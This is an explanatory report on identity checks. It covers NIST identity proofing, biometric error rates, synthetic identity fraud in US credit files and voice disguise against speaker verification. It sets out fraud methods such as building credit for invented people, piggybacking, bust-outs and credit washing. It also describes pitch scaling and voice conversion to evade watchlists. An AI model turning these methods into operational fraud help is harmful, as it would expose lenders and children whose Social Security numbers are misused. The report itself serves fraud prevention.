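# Why identity checks built to stop impersonation miss invented people, and what this means for AI agents

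## What an identity check compares

Banks, government agencies, employers and online platforms all use identity verification to decide whom they are dealing with. Most divide it into two checks. When someone opens an account, identity proofing tries to establish that the claimed person exists and that the applicant is that person. At each later visit, authentication checks only whether the same party has come back, for example by using a password, fingerprint or security key.

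The familiar way to cheat such a system is impersonation, in which a thief gets into somebody else's account. A less familiar way is to open an account for a person who does not exist, which the financial industry calls synthetic identity fraud. An invented identity may use some real data, such as a child's Social Security number (the number under which the US government records a person's earnings and benefits), but the name and data together don't belong to any real person. This fraud needs a different defence because authentication compares the visitor with a record, and in this case the cheat supplied that record.

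### One account, from sign-up to login

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides identity proofing into three steps: resolution, validation and verification. The volume, SP 800-63A-4, is part of a set that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies and that private companies may also follow.

Suppose Maria Novak applies online to a benefits agency. In resolution, the agency collects enough information to distinguish her from everyone else it serves: her name, date of birth and address, a government identifier such as her Social Security number, and one or two pieces of evidence, perhaps a driving licence. In validation, it examines the licence for signs of forgery and compares the details with another body's records, such as those of the state motor vehicle department. In verification, it checks that the applicant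 is the person to whom the state issued the licence. Novak might enter a code that the agency has posted to her address, log in to her bank account, report the exact amount of a tiny deposit to it, or let the agency compare her face with the photo on the licence. Temoshok and colleagues forbid using quiz questions about her past for verification.

The agency then enrols her by opening an account and binding to it one or more authenticators, which are things she controls and can use to log in, such as a password, a phone or a cryptographic key. It also sends a notice to an address it has validated, explaining what to do if the recipient did not apply. If a thief had used Novak's papers, she might find out from this notice.

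After that, the agency can stop using the licence. If Novak enrolled a key, her device keeps a secret number, the private key, and the agency stores the matching public key. At each login the agency sends a fresh random message, her device signs it with the private key, and the agency checks the signature with the public key. According to the companion volume on authentication in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), success gives reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the one who came before. The exchange doesn't use Novak's name, and NIST even allows the identifier a login produces to be a pseudonym.

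### Scores and thresholds

A signature is either valid or not, but faces, voices and fingerprints vary from one capture to the next, so the designer of a biometric system has to decide how similar two samples must be to count as a match. In one-to-one comparison, the system compares a new sample with the single record of the person the visitor claims to be and produces a similarity score. It accepts the visitor if the score is at or above a threshold set by the operator, and refuses otherwise. The system can wrongly accept a different person, which is called a false match, or wrongly refuse the right one, which is called a false non-match.

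Imagine a test with 1,000 attempts by rightful account holders and 1,000 attempts by other people, all scored from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | Rightful holders refused | Other people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 (1%) | 90 (9%) |
| 60 | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |
| 70 | 80 (8%) | 5 (0.5%) |

Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more customers. At a threshold of 60, both error rates are 3%, so this imaginary system has an equal error rate (EER) of 3%. A system that guessed at random would have an EER of 50%. The EER is useful for comparing systems, but an operator may have good reason to choose a different threshold. For proofing, Temoshok and colleagues treat admitting a stranger as the worse error, allowing at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons but up to one false non-match in 100.

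The EER is less useful when the strangers use masks or recordings. For systems that detect such fakes, Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, advises testers to fix the share of attacks that get through, at 5% for instance, and report how many honest users the system flags at that setting, instead of using the EER. An example in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing these detectors, shows that a single pooled figure can hide a weakness. One system stops every attempt with nine kinds of fake and no attempt with the tenth, for a detection rate of 90%. Another stops 85% of attempts with each kind. The first has the higher overall rate, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind gets in every time.

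False match and false non-match rates measure how well a system distinguishes the person who made a record from everyone else. Neither measures whether that person lied about who he was. If he did, the system still accepts him when he returns, and a tester would score that as a correct result.

### Impostors and concealers

Biometric standards distinguish two kinds of attacker. An impostor, as Busch defines the term, tries to be matched to someone else's record, while a concealer tries to avoid being matched to his own. A concealer does not have to match any record, whereas an impostor, according to ISO/IEC, typically has to get past the detector of fakes, pass the checks on sample quality, and then match a record.

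The fuller text in the standard's Czech edition, ISO/IEC (2024), describes what each attacker has to make. An impostor who targets a particular account holder needs an artefact that looks natural to the detector, has adequate quality, and yields features that match the target's record. Busch shows one such artefact, a custom silicone mask that cost more than 3,000 US dollars. A concealer's artefact should also look natural and yield usable features, but those features should match no stored record. A smudge that the machine cannot read is of little use to a concealer, since the operator may try again or handle the case as an exception.

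A system protecting a locked account succeeds by refusing to match an impostor, while one checking a watchlist of wanted people succeeds by finding the match a concealer hoped to avoid. The same person can be both impostor and concealer, as when somebody wears another person's face and so hides his own. ISO/IEC also mention that a person forced to unlock a device may obscure a fingerprint in the hope of being refused.

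Both definitions assume that a record already exists, either of the person the impostor claims to be or of the concealer, who is trying not to be matched to it.

### The applicant who writes the record

Suppose a man invents a person called Daniel Marsh and signs up under that name at the same agency. Assume for now that he gets through proofing. He enrols his own face and a key on his own phone, so the face and signature checks succeed at every later visit. He is not an impostor, because there is no real Marsh whose record he has to match. He is also not a concealer at this account, because he wants to match his own record and does. The kind of letter that might have warned Maria Novak goes to an address he controls, so nobody complains.

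ISO/IEC comes closest to this case in a list of weak points at enrolment. The list includes synthetic biometric characteristics that come from no real person, another person's characteristics, "universal" characteristics common to many people, and characteristics that the holder can alter consistently. ISO/IEC also notes that staff often supervise enrolment, while later verification is less likely to be supervised, so a fake is more likely to be caught at enrolment.

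But the man behind Daniel Marsh doesn't need a synthetic face, because he is lying about his name. Even a perfect detector of masks and generated images would correctly classify him as a live person.

Stronger authentication does not reveal that Daniel Marsh is invented. NIST grades logins at three assurance levels. The first requires only one factor, such as a password, and the second requires two distinct factors. The third requires a key that nobody can export from the device that holds it, as well as resistance to phishing, which tricks people into giving up their login secrets. As the level rises, NIST moves from "basic" to "very high" confidence, but only that the visitor controls an authenticator bound to the account. The highest level keeps thieves out of Maria Novak's account. It protects Marsh's account in the same way, so only the man who invented him can get in, and it ties the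 account to that man more firmly than a password would.

NIST did this deliberately. According to its *Change Log*, an earlier revision of the guidelines separated the strength of authentication from confidence in a claimed identity, in part to support strong logins under a pseudonym. The operators of a discussion forum, for example, may want to be sure that the same writer has returned but not need the writer's name. Where the name does matter, the time to catch a false one is at sign-up, and NIST designed even its lowest level of proofing, identity assurance level 1 (IAL1), to protect against synthetic identities.

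### Four questions

People who talk of verifying an identity may have any of four questions in mind:

1. Is this the same party as before?
2. Does the claimed person exist?
3. How many identities does one party hold?
4. Who answers for what the identity does?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Daniel Marsh passes the same-party test at every login but fails the existence test. In the introduction to its guidelines, NIST says that one person may have several digital identities, and that the real person behind a digital identity may be unknown. Neither situation necessarily involves fraud.

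Temoshok and colleagues recognise that people can have honest reasons for holding more than one account. Maria Novak, for example, might use a service both as herself and as the representative of a business. A provider that allows this must keep a map of all accounts that share a government identifier or common core details. If the man who invented Daniel Marsh also invented a second person with a different identifier and birthday, the map would not connect the two. To link them, the provider would have to search its whole collection of faces or fingerprints for duplicates, which the guidelines permit but do not require.

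Accountability is even harder to establish. Temoshok and colleagues give accountability for high-risk actions, such as changing the rate at which a dam releases water, as one reason to verify people's identities. But a true name on an account doesn't show who used it, because a real person with genuine papers can open an account and lend it to somebody else. NIST says that its authentication levels guard against the theft of credentials but are not intended to guard against a holder who gives them away, and that very few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing.

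NIST's guidelines also cover only natural persons (human beings). They do not explicitly address authentication between machines, or software that accesses a service on someone's behalf. The accountability question for an AI agent, which acts for a person or organisation (its principal), therefore has to be answered from other sources.

### What sign-up checks, and against which source

Only a check on whether Daniel Marsh exists could stop him. NIST reworked IAL1 in the 2025 revision partly to combat identity fraud. Under the rules that Temoshok and colleagues set out, the provider collects one piece of evidence, checks every core detail and the government identifier against an outside source, and confirms by one method that the applicant controls the evidence. Comparing faces is optional at this level. At every level, the provider must also consult death records. That can expose an identity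 built from a dead person's data, but not an invented person whose details belong to no dead person.

The check then depends heavily on the outside source. Temoshok and colleagues accept two kinds, authoritative and credible. An authoritative source issued the document or number, or has direct access to the issuer's information. Examples are a state motor vehicle department for a driving licence and the Social Security Administration for a Social Security number. A credible source either can trace its information to an authoritative source, or keeps details from several places and compares them to check that they are accurate, consistent and up to date. Regulators oversee credible sources under laws such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers the companies that compile Americans' credit histories.

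An issuer can compare a number with what it recorded when it issued that number. A compiled file is weaker evidence that someone exists, because its matching records may all have come from one person. The man behind Daniel Marsh could give the same name, birthday and address to a phone company, a bank and a lender. Temoshok and colleagues give a similar example of synthetic identity fraud, in which someone opens a credit card under a fake name to create a credit file. They also list phone and bank accounts as examples of "fair" evidence, the weakest of three grades, and one piece of fair evidence can be enough at IAL1. An account that passed one company's proofing can thus help its holder pass the next company's. The main obstacle is the government identifier, and its effectiveness depends on whether anyone asks the issuer to check the number, name and birthday together.

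The rule for validating core details is the same at IAL1, IAL2 and IAL3. IAL2 requires more or better evidence and a firmer link between the evidence and the applicant. IAL3 adds an on-site session with a trained agent and the collection of at least one biometric sample. NIST aims these additions mostly at forged documents, stolen documents and social engineering. They also help indirectly to establish that the applicant exists, because the issuer of "superior" evidence, such as a US passport, must have confirmed the holder's physical existence at an attended session. The provider then relies on the issuer's proofing instead of its own, and on its own ability to recognise a genuine document. Automated document scanners meet the requirement even if they pass one in ten fraudulent documents.

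Refusing every applicant who doesn't appear in an authoritative record would also shut out real people. Temoshok and colleagues list people without bank accounts or much credit history, people experiencing homelessness, victims of disasters and children among those who may need help with identity proofing. On paper, a nineteen-year-old who has never borrowed money can look much like an invented borrower. For applicants who need help, providers can offer a "trusted referee", a trained member of staff who may decide on the basis of risk. Where no authoritative or credible record is available, the referee may compare the applicant's documents with one another for consistency. This rule is humane and probably necessary, but it relies on consistency that someone inventing a person can arrange.

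## Borrowers who do not exist: synthetic identities in US credit files

American lenders usually know nothing about their applicants, so they ask credit bureaus such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which collect reports from lenders on how people have repaid their debts. NIST accepts this kind of compiled record as a credible source, but someone who invents a borrower can supply much of the information in that borrower's file.

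### What counts as a synthetic identity

Lenders long defined synthetic identity fraud in different ways, which made their figures hard to compare. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, therefore asked 12 fraud experts to agree on one definition. The Federal Reserve's *Defining Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2021) defines it as combining pieces of personal information "to fabricate a person or entity" for a dishonest act that brings personal or financial gain. Use of this definition is voluntary.

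The experts divided the personal information used in synthetic identities into primary and secondary elements. The primary elements are name, date of birth, Social Security number and other government identifiers, such as a passport number. Together, these normally identify a single person. The secondary elements, which can support an identity but not establish one, are postal and email addresses, phone numbers, and digital traces such as a device ID or IP address.

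Usually, only the Social Security number in a synthetic identity is real. The Federal Reserve's *When Payments Fraud Wears a ‘New Face’* describes a fraudster who takes a valid number that nobody is actively using and adds a fictional name, date of birth and address.

Not everyone who uses a synthetic identity plans to steal. The 2021 definition lists "payment default schemes", in which the borrower never means to repay, and "credit repair", in which someone hides his own bad debts behind a new identity. A third use is "fraud for living", in which a person who can't or won't use his own details to get a job, a flat or a bank account uses different ones and intends to pay his bills. A lender that looks only for missed payments won't find him, so the definition depends on how someone made the identity, regardless of payment behaviour.

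### How a refusal starts a credit file

Suppose the man who invented Daniel Marsh applies for a low-limit credit card in Marsh's name. The lender sends an inquiry to a credit bureau, learns that Marsh has no credit history, and typically turns him down. But the inquiry creates a credit file for Marsh, which so far records only that he applied for credit.

He keeps applying until a lender approves a small loan or card. Then he pays on time for months or even years, which earns him higher limits and more accounts. The Federal Reserve also describes a shortcut called piggybacking, in which he pays a cardholder with good credit to add Marsh to the account briefly as an authorised user. Eventually he borrows as much as he can and disappears, which the industry calls a bust-out. He may then try the scheme again with the same identity.

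Until the bust-out, every entry in Marsh's file may be accurate, because somebody did apply on that date and somebody did pay those bills. The bureau has correctly recorded a customer's conduct without establishing who the customer was. Other companies then rely on the record, and the lender's own staff may treat the original approval as lasting evidence that Marsh is genuine, as TransUnion's *Synthetic Identities Gain Power From the Trust Organizations Give Them* points out.

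Detection research has mostly focused on other parts of the problem. *AI-Based Identity Fraud Detection* (Zhang, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers published between 2020 and 2024. The only method it found for the login was biometric recognition. Other papers covered detecting faked biometrics and forged documents, and the rest covered monitoring customers after login by comparing their behaviour with a baseline. Marsh's baseline is a history of careful repayment that his inventor built up on purpose. A sudden spending spree would stand out against it, but by then the lender has already granted the credit.

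### Seven thousand people in New Jersey

In February 2013 federal agents arrested 13 of 18 people charged with running this fraud on a very large scale. According to *Eighteen People Charged in International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2013), the ring invented more than 7,000 people and obtained over 25,000 credit cards in their names. Prosecutors described three steps: "make up" an identity, "pump up" its credit, and "run up" debts.

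The ring gave its borrowers good credit records without waiting years for them to build up. It set up dozens of sham companies, some of which acted as furnishers, the firms that report account data to the bureaus. These furnishers sent in false credit histories for the companies' supposed owners and employees, and the bureaus accepted the data as true and added it to their files. Some defendants also sold one another fake lines of credit.

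The sham companies turned the cards into cash by obtaining card terminals and charging the cards for sales that never took place. Several jewellery stores did the same and split the proceeds. Confirmed losses exceeded 200 million dollars, or very roughly 29,000 dollars for each invented person. The ring's leader later received 80 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Sentenced*. Of the last two of the 22 people convicted, one got a year and the other six months, as CBS News reported in *Final 2 Defendants Sentenced In Credit Card Fraud Scheme*.

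The 7,000 people shared about 1,800 mailing addresses, roughly four to an address. Such overlaps can expose a fraud ring, because a lender may notice that several seemingly unrelated applicants share a phone number or post office box, even if each application looks fine on its own. Socure's *Fraudsters are Changing the Playbook* (2026) argues that AI is removing this clue by producing clean, distinct contact details for each identity. Socure, which sells identity verification, projects that almost every email address in its fraud data will be unique by 2027, but that postal addresses may take until 2032, presumably because banks still have to mail the card somewhere. Both dates are rough guesses that extend a recent trend in one vendor's data.

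### Why nobody reports it

Marsh's bills go to his inventor, so no victim sees them and complains. When the payments stop, the lender has an unpaid debt and a customer who no longer answers. The Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud* notes that this can look like bankruptcy, another hardship or poor money management. The lender then writes off the debt as an ordinary credit loss. Before that, according to TransUnion, the lender's collections staff may spend time and money pursuing a person who does not exist.

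The wrong label also makes the next fraud harder to catch. Banks train detection software on past cases, and if the records describe Marsh as a customer who ran into financial trouble, the software will learn to treat his earlier behaviour as normal. Since nobody has marked his identity as fraudulent, the person who invented him can also use it again.

Marsh's inventor can even try to clean the file through credit washing, in which a borrower disputes genuine debts by claiming that an identity thief ran them up. US law lets consumers dispute inaccurate entries so that real victims of impersonation can clear their names, and the inventor can use the same process to claim that somebody impersonated Marsh. According to TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026), the written-off debt that disappeared from US credit reports after consumers themselves disputed it rose from $923 million at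 the end of 2024 to $2.2 billion a year later. That total includes debts disputed by honest victims, and nobody has published a reliable split between honest and false claims.

The real holder of the Social Security number could complain, but fraudsters favour people who are unlikely to notice. The Federal Reserve names children, the elderly, homeless people and prisoners as the most likely victims. A child generally doesn't apply for credit before 18, so a fraudster may use the number for years. When the child finally applies for a loan, the lender may refuse because of debts she has never heard of, and she then has to prove that they aren't hers. The Boston Fed's *A victimless crime?* also counts as victims the people and businesses that struggled through the pandemic while loans that could have gone to them went to synthetic identities.

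### The clue that random numbers removed

Lenders could once test a Social Security number without asking anyone. From 1972, the first three digits reflected the state in the applicant's mailing address, according to the Social Security Administration. The next two digits were a group number, and the agency published lists of the groups it had issued so far in each area. A lender could use old lists to work out roughly where and when the agency had issued a number.

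Suppose Marsh says he was born in Ohio in 1980, but his number comes from a block that the agency opened in Florida in 2005. This wouldn't prove fraud, since he might have grown up abroad and got his first number when he moved to Florida that year. But if he said he had lived in Ohio all his life, he would need to explain the mismatch.

The Social Security Administration began assigning new numbers at random on 25 June 2011. Its *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* gives two reasons: to make the supply last longer, and to make it harder to reconstruct someone's number from public information. The second protects real people against impersonation, because a thief who knew where and when Maria Novak was born could narrow down her number. But the pattern that made this possible had also helped lenders, and randomly assigned numbers don't have it.

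The old check still works for numbers issued before the change. For newer ones, a lender can sometimes tell from the digits that the agency issued the number after the change, but not when or where. The oldest children who received random numbers at birth are only 15 in December 2026, so for now an adult with such a number is usually either someone who got a first number late, such as an immigrant, or someone using a child's number. The lender can't tell which from the digits. In mid-2029 those children will begin to turn 18 and apply for credit, and lenders will then be able to infer even less from the number.

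### How much it costs

Lenders misfile so many of these losses that no one has a reliable total, and the published figures do not all measure the same thing.

The largest widely quoted estimate of losses from synthetic identities is 20 billion dollars for 2020. The Federal Reserve and the Boston Fed repeat it, but it comes from FiVerity, a fraud-detection company that based it on confirmed synthetic profiles in its own network. For the same year, the research firm Aite Group estimated 1.8 billion in a report sponsored by TransUnion. Aite counted only business losses on unsecured credit (cards and loans without collateral) in the United States. That narrower scope may explain part of the elevenfold gap, but hardly all of it.

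A newer report by the research firm Datos Insights and Mitek, which sells identity checks, starts from the same 1.8 billion dollars. It puts losses on unsecured credit at 2.94 billion dollars in 2025, as Biometric Update wrote in *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*, and projects more than 3.1 billion for 2026, according to CFO Dive. The report draws on interviews and a survey of 114 fraud executives, as RegTech Analyst explained in *Why synthetic fraud is now a systemic risk for banks*. Its growth rate for the fraud, about 16% a year, doesn't quite fit its loss figures. A rise from 1.8 to 2.94 billion in five years is about 10% a year, and a rise to 3.1 billion would be only about 5% more. The 16% may refer to the number of attacks, or to something else besides losses.

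TransUnion measures exposure, the total credit available to identities that it believes to be synthetic. Across car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans, it found exposure of $2.0 billion at the end of 2021, $3.1 billion at the end of 2024 and $2.6 billion at the end of 2025. An unused card counts at its full limit, so exposure does not measure losses. The company also revises its figures, and TransUnion (2025) originally gave $3.3 billion for the end of 2024. The company suggests that the fall in 2025 may mean fraudsters are moving to less-prepared industries, such as education, government and healthcare. Lenders may also have got better at keeping invented borrowers out, or those borrowers may have got better at avoiding detection by TransUnion. The exposure figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

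Forecasts are even weaker. Socure predicted losses of 5 billion dollars for 2024, and Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud to hit $5B in two years* shows that the calculation started by assuming that between 1% and 3% of accounts were synthetic. Assuming 3% gives a loss estimate three times as large as assuming 1%.

Vendors disagree even about whether synthetic fraud is rising or falling. SentiLink, another fraud-detection company, examined more than 236 million applications from the second half of 2025. It used data on how real accounts had turned out to estimate the probability that each application was fraudulent, then averaged the results. *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 2H 2025?* (Custer, 2026) reports an average rate of 0.58% for synthetic fraud, falling from about 0.67% to 0.48% over the six months. Identity theft was almost ten times as common, at 5.61%. Biometric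 Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8x in 2025* reports that LexisNexis recorded an eightfold rise in synthetic fraud during 2025, although it still ranked third among the types of fraud in the company's data.

The most defensible estimate of US unsecured credit losses from synthetic identities seems to be a few billion dollars a year. The $20 billion figure depends on how well one company's network represents the whole country, and anyone quoting it should say so.

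### Asking the issuer

Someone who invents a borrower can fill a credit file but can't easily change the record the Social Security Administration made when it issued a Social Security number. Lenders could already ask the agency to check a number, but they needed the holder's written consent and could not make the request electronically. In 2018, Congress ordered the agency to provide an electronic service. The resulting service, eCBSV (electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification), has been open to all eligible institutions since February 2022.

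The applicant signs a consent form, on paper or electronically, and the lender submits a name, Social Security number and date of birth. According to the Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*, the lender receives a "yes" or a "no", and with a "no" it learns which item failed to match. The lender is also told if the agency has recorded the holder's death. If Marsh's number belongs to an eight-year-old girl, the name and date of birth will not match, however good his credit history is.

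Use of the service is substantial but far from universal. The Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)* reports 21 participating entities and about 58 million requests in fiscal year 2024. Some of the 21 are service providers that may act for many banks, so the number of lenders involved is probably much higher. Still, SentiLink's sample contained four times as many applications in half a year as the service had requests in the full year, though some were for phone contracts.

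Price may be one reason, at least for small lenders. ABA Banking Journal reported in *Enhancements, cost reductions announced for Social Security verification system* that the agency announced lower costs and improvements to the service in March 2025. Under the fees that took effect that April, an institution pays 5,100 dollars a year for up to 10,000 checks, or at least 51 cents each. One that buys up to 200 million checks pays about 5.9 million dollars, or roughly 3 cents each if it uses them all. The law requires the agency to recover the service's costs, and by the end of fiscal year 2024 it had not recovered 25.5 million of the 66.3 million dollars it had spent.

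The agency warns that a match "does not authenticate the identity" of the number's holder. A match confirms that the three details belong together, so a thief who has stolen all three from the same person will also get a "yes". Full Social Security numbers were exposed in 78% of the US breaches that TransUnion examined in 2025. The consent form does not stop such a thief, because the applicant signs it and the agency does not separately ask the real holder. A lender still has to check that the applicant is the person described, for instance by examining a document, which a fraudster may now have generated with AI.

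If lenders ask the issuer more often, fraudsters will have more reason to use real identities. Socure reported in October 2026 that offenders are targeting more businesses and using genuine identities to get past traditional checks, according to *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026). This finding again comes from a company that sells such checks, and it doesn't establish that eCBSV caused the change. But it fits the LexisNexis data, in which 38% of recorded fraud, the largest category, was by customers who cheated under their own names, for example by failing to repay loans or falsely disputing charges. These customers exist and are who they say they are, so neither proofing nor authentication would expose them.

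### False alarms and honest newcomers

Many lenders also use software that estimates how likely an applicant is to be synthetic. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when invented applicants are rare.

If 1 in 1,000 applicants is invented, a pool of 100,000 contains 100 invented applicants and 99,900 honest ones. A detector that catches 90% of the invented applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 90 invented applicants and 999 honest ones. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged applicants would be invented. The other rows of the table show the results if invented applicants are as common as SentiLink estimates, or if the detector wrongly flags a tenth as many honest applicants.

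| Share of applicants who are invented | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Invented people caught | Honest people flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.58% | 1% | 522 | 994 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The detector in the first row is still useful. An alarm raises the chance that an applicant is invented from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12, which justifies a closer look but is a poor reason to refuse someone a loan.

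The mistakes also fall unevenly. Common warning signs of an invented borrower include a thin credit history, a new phone number or email address, and several recent applications for credit. A nurse who recently moved to the United States or a nineteen-year-old applying for his first card may show all of them. Suppose that 10,000 of the honest applicants in the first row are newcomers like these, and that the detector flags 8% of them but only about 0.2% of the other honest applicants. The overall error rate is still 1%, so a lender that looked only at that rate would not notice that 800 of the 999 people wrongly flagged are newcomers.

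Distrusting newcomers as a group would not solve the problem either. Even if all the invented applicants looked like newcomers, the detector would catch 90 of them but also flag 800 honest newcomers, so only about one in ten of its flags in that group would be correct.

Checking with the issuer is fairer to newcomers than checking a credit file, because the Social Security Administration's record begins when it issues a number, whether or not the holder has ever borrowed. Suppose the lender runs an eCBSV check on all 1,089 flagged applicants, and the 90 invented ones fail along with 2% of the honest ones, perhaps because of a misspelling or a name change after marriage. That leaves about 110 suspects, of whom 90 are invented. The two checks work well together because they use different evidence, but they would work less well if some of the 90 had stolen complete sets of details.

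About 20 honest people would still be among the suspects, and they would need some way to find out what went wrong. In October 2026 TransUnion launched risk scores for synthetic identities and credit washing, partly to help lenders explain unfavourable decisions under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (McConvey, 2026, *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*). The eCBSV user agreement, however, forbids a lender to tell the applicant which detail failed to match. The rule makes sense as a precaution, since a fraudster could otherwise correct his guesses one at a time. But a woman whose married name has not reached the agency's records can't learn from the lender that her name was the problem.

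## Disguised and artificial voices in speaker recognition

When customers telephone, a bank can't examine their faces or documents, but it can record their voices. Speaker verification software estimates whether two recordings come from the same person. A bank can use the software to keep strangers out of Maria Novak's account, or to look for callers who have defrauded the bank before, perhaps including the man behind Daniel Marsh. A caller who disguises his voice will normally fail to get into Novak's account, but he may evade a search for known fraudsters.

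### From a recording to a distance

The software first turns each recording into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Comparing the sound waves point by point would not work, because Novak never says a sentence the same way twice. *When Automatic Voice Disguise Meets Automatic Speaker Verification* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical system. It cuts the speech into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds and computes 72 numbers for each, which describe how the sound's energy varies with frequency and how that pattern is changing. A neural network processes the slices and pools the results over the whole recording, so a short call and a long one both yield 512 numbers. A last step reduces these to 200.

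The network learned to do this from about 172,000 recordings of 7,323 people, with each recording labelled by speaker. Training adjusts the network until recordings of the same person produce vectors close together and recordings of different people produce vectors far apart. The bank's customers don't have to be among the 7,323, because the network can also compute vectors for new voices.

Many systems compare two vectors using the cosine of the angle between them. They multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the two lengths. For example, if vectors had only two numbers and Novak's stored vector were (3, 4), a new call that gave (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A call that gave (4, −3) would have a similarity of (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0. A bank with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first caller and refuse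 the second.

This works well on undisguised speech. In the TidyVoice Challenge, a 2026 contest in recognising speakers across languages, the leading team had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.39%. But *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating a voice as a fixed imprint like a fingerprint. People produce speech anew each time, and it changes with their age, emotions and speaking style. The microphone also affects how they sound in a recording. Software with a low error rate in one test may therefore do much worse under other conditions.

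### Guarding an account and searching a watchlist

A thief who phones the bank as Maria Novak has to match her stored voice vector, so disguising his own voice does not help by itself.

In a watchlist search, the bank compares each caller with recordings of known fraudsters. According to Yang and colleagues, two Bell Laboratories researchers proposed a similar search in a classified report in 1944. They suggested keeping files of known enemy speakers and comparing intercepted radio messages with them, and they already noted that speakers might disguise their voices.

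Suppose the man behind Marsh is on such a list because he ran a bust-out under another name last year. He would want a non-match, which makes him a concealer even though he is calling about an account he opened.

The size of the list helps him. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 1,000 comparisons, an innocent caller checked against a list of 1,000 people has a chance of 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, of matching somebody on it, assuming the errors are independent. To reduce that to about 1%, the bank would need a threshold so strict that strangers match only once in 100,000 comparisons. The stricter the threshold, the less he has to change his voice to escape a match. The bank could instead rank the list by similarity and have staff listen to the closest few candidates, which limits the alarms but takes staff time on every call.

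### Three ways to alter a voice

Pitch scaling multiplies all the frequencies in a voice by the same factor. Audio software usually measures the change in semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys, and a shift of *n* semitones multiplies the pitch by 2<sup>*n*/12</sup>. Raising a voice of 120 hertz by four semitones gives about 151 hertz.

Vocal-tract warping imitates a throat and mouth of a different length, which affects which frequencies are strongest in a person's speech. Engineers invented vocal tract length normalisation to correct for this and help machines recognise words from any speaker, but the same operation can disguise a voice. It shifts some frequencies proportionally more than others, rather than multiplying them all by one factor. One common version moves the middle frequencies most and leaves the lowest and highest unchanged.

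Voice conversion makes speech sound as if a particular other person had said the same words. It is the only one of these three methods that needs a target speaker. In 2020, voice conversion usually required collecting recordings of the target and training a model to map one voice onto the other, whereas free audio editors could already change pitch.

### Undoing a disguise

Zheng and colleagues measured how much each method impaired speaker verification and whether they could reverse the disguise. For pitch scaling and warping, they used 678 noisy, real-world recordings of 40 people and drew 10,000 test pairs for each method. Each pair had one normal and one disguised recording, from the same person or from two different people. For voice conversion, they used 1,600 pairs from eight speakers. Without disguise, their system had an EER of 2.06% on a standard list of pairs from the same 40-person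 collection.

| Disguise | EER before restoration | EER after the best restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch scaling | 38.8% | 7.1% |
| Vocal-tract warping | 34.3% | 18.5% |
| Voice conversion | 43.9% | 43.5% |

To restore a pitch-scaled voice, the researchers shifted the disguised recording by every whole number of semitones from −11 to 11, used the verification software to compare all 23 versions with the normal recording, and kept the closest. One version should be very close if both recordings came from the same person, but not otherwise. An older method, which estimated the shift from the average pitch of the two recordings, only reduced the EER to about 31%.

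In a small listening test, people judging pitch-scaled pairs did no better than chance, and restoration cut their error rate to 13%. But trying 23 versions of a recording also gives a stranger 23 chances to resemble the person on file. The procedure also made results worse on undisguised recordings. A bank searching a watchlist of 1,000 people would need 23,000 comparisons per call.

The failure with voice conversion in the table shows only that approximate methods of reversing it did not work. Conversion changes a voice in too many ways for one number to describe, so the pitch scaling and warping that the researchers tried could only approximate the right operation. Later researchers mostly stopped trying to recover the original sound and instead trained the verification software on disguised speech, so that it could learn which traces of the speaker survive.

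### Artificial speakers and informed attackers

Much of that work comes from VoicePrivacy, a research initiative that has run contests in voice anonymisation since 2020. It aims to protect speakers, so its "attacker" is anyone who tries to identify them. In the watchlist case, that would be the bank's fraud team.

Many anonymisation systems separate speech into its words, its pitch and rhythm, and a vector that represents the speaker's voice. They replace that vector with another and synthesise the speech again. The new voice, called a pseudo-speaker, can be artificial and match no real person. A caller can therefore use voice conversion without impersonating anyone.

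How well anonymisation hides a speaker depends on what the attacker knows. A "semi-informed" attacker has the same anonymisation tool as the speaker. He trains his software on many recordings disguised with that tool, disguises his reference recordings of each suspect in the same way, and then compares them with the speaker's disguised recording.

In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited researchers to attack seven anonymisation systems on these terms: three standard baselines and four systems built by entrants in the 2024 VoicePrivacy contest. Eleven teams submitted results, which the organisers scored on 997 same-speaker and 20,653 different-speaker comparisons. The most successful team adapted an existing speaker-recognition network to the anonymised speech. Depending on the system, the best attackers lowered the equal error rate (EER)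 by 7 to 18 percentage points compared with the attacker used in 2024. Earlier tests had therefore overestimated the protection, but the best anonymisation systems still left attackers with an EER above 25%.

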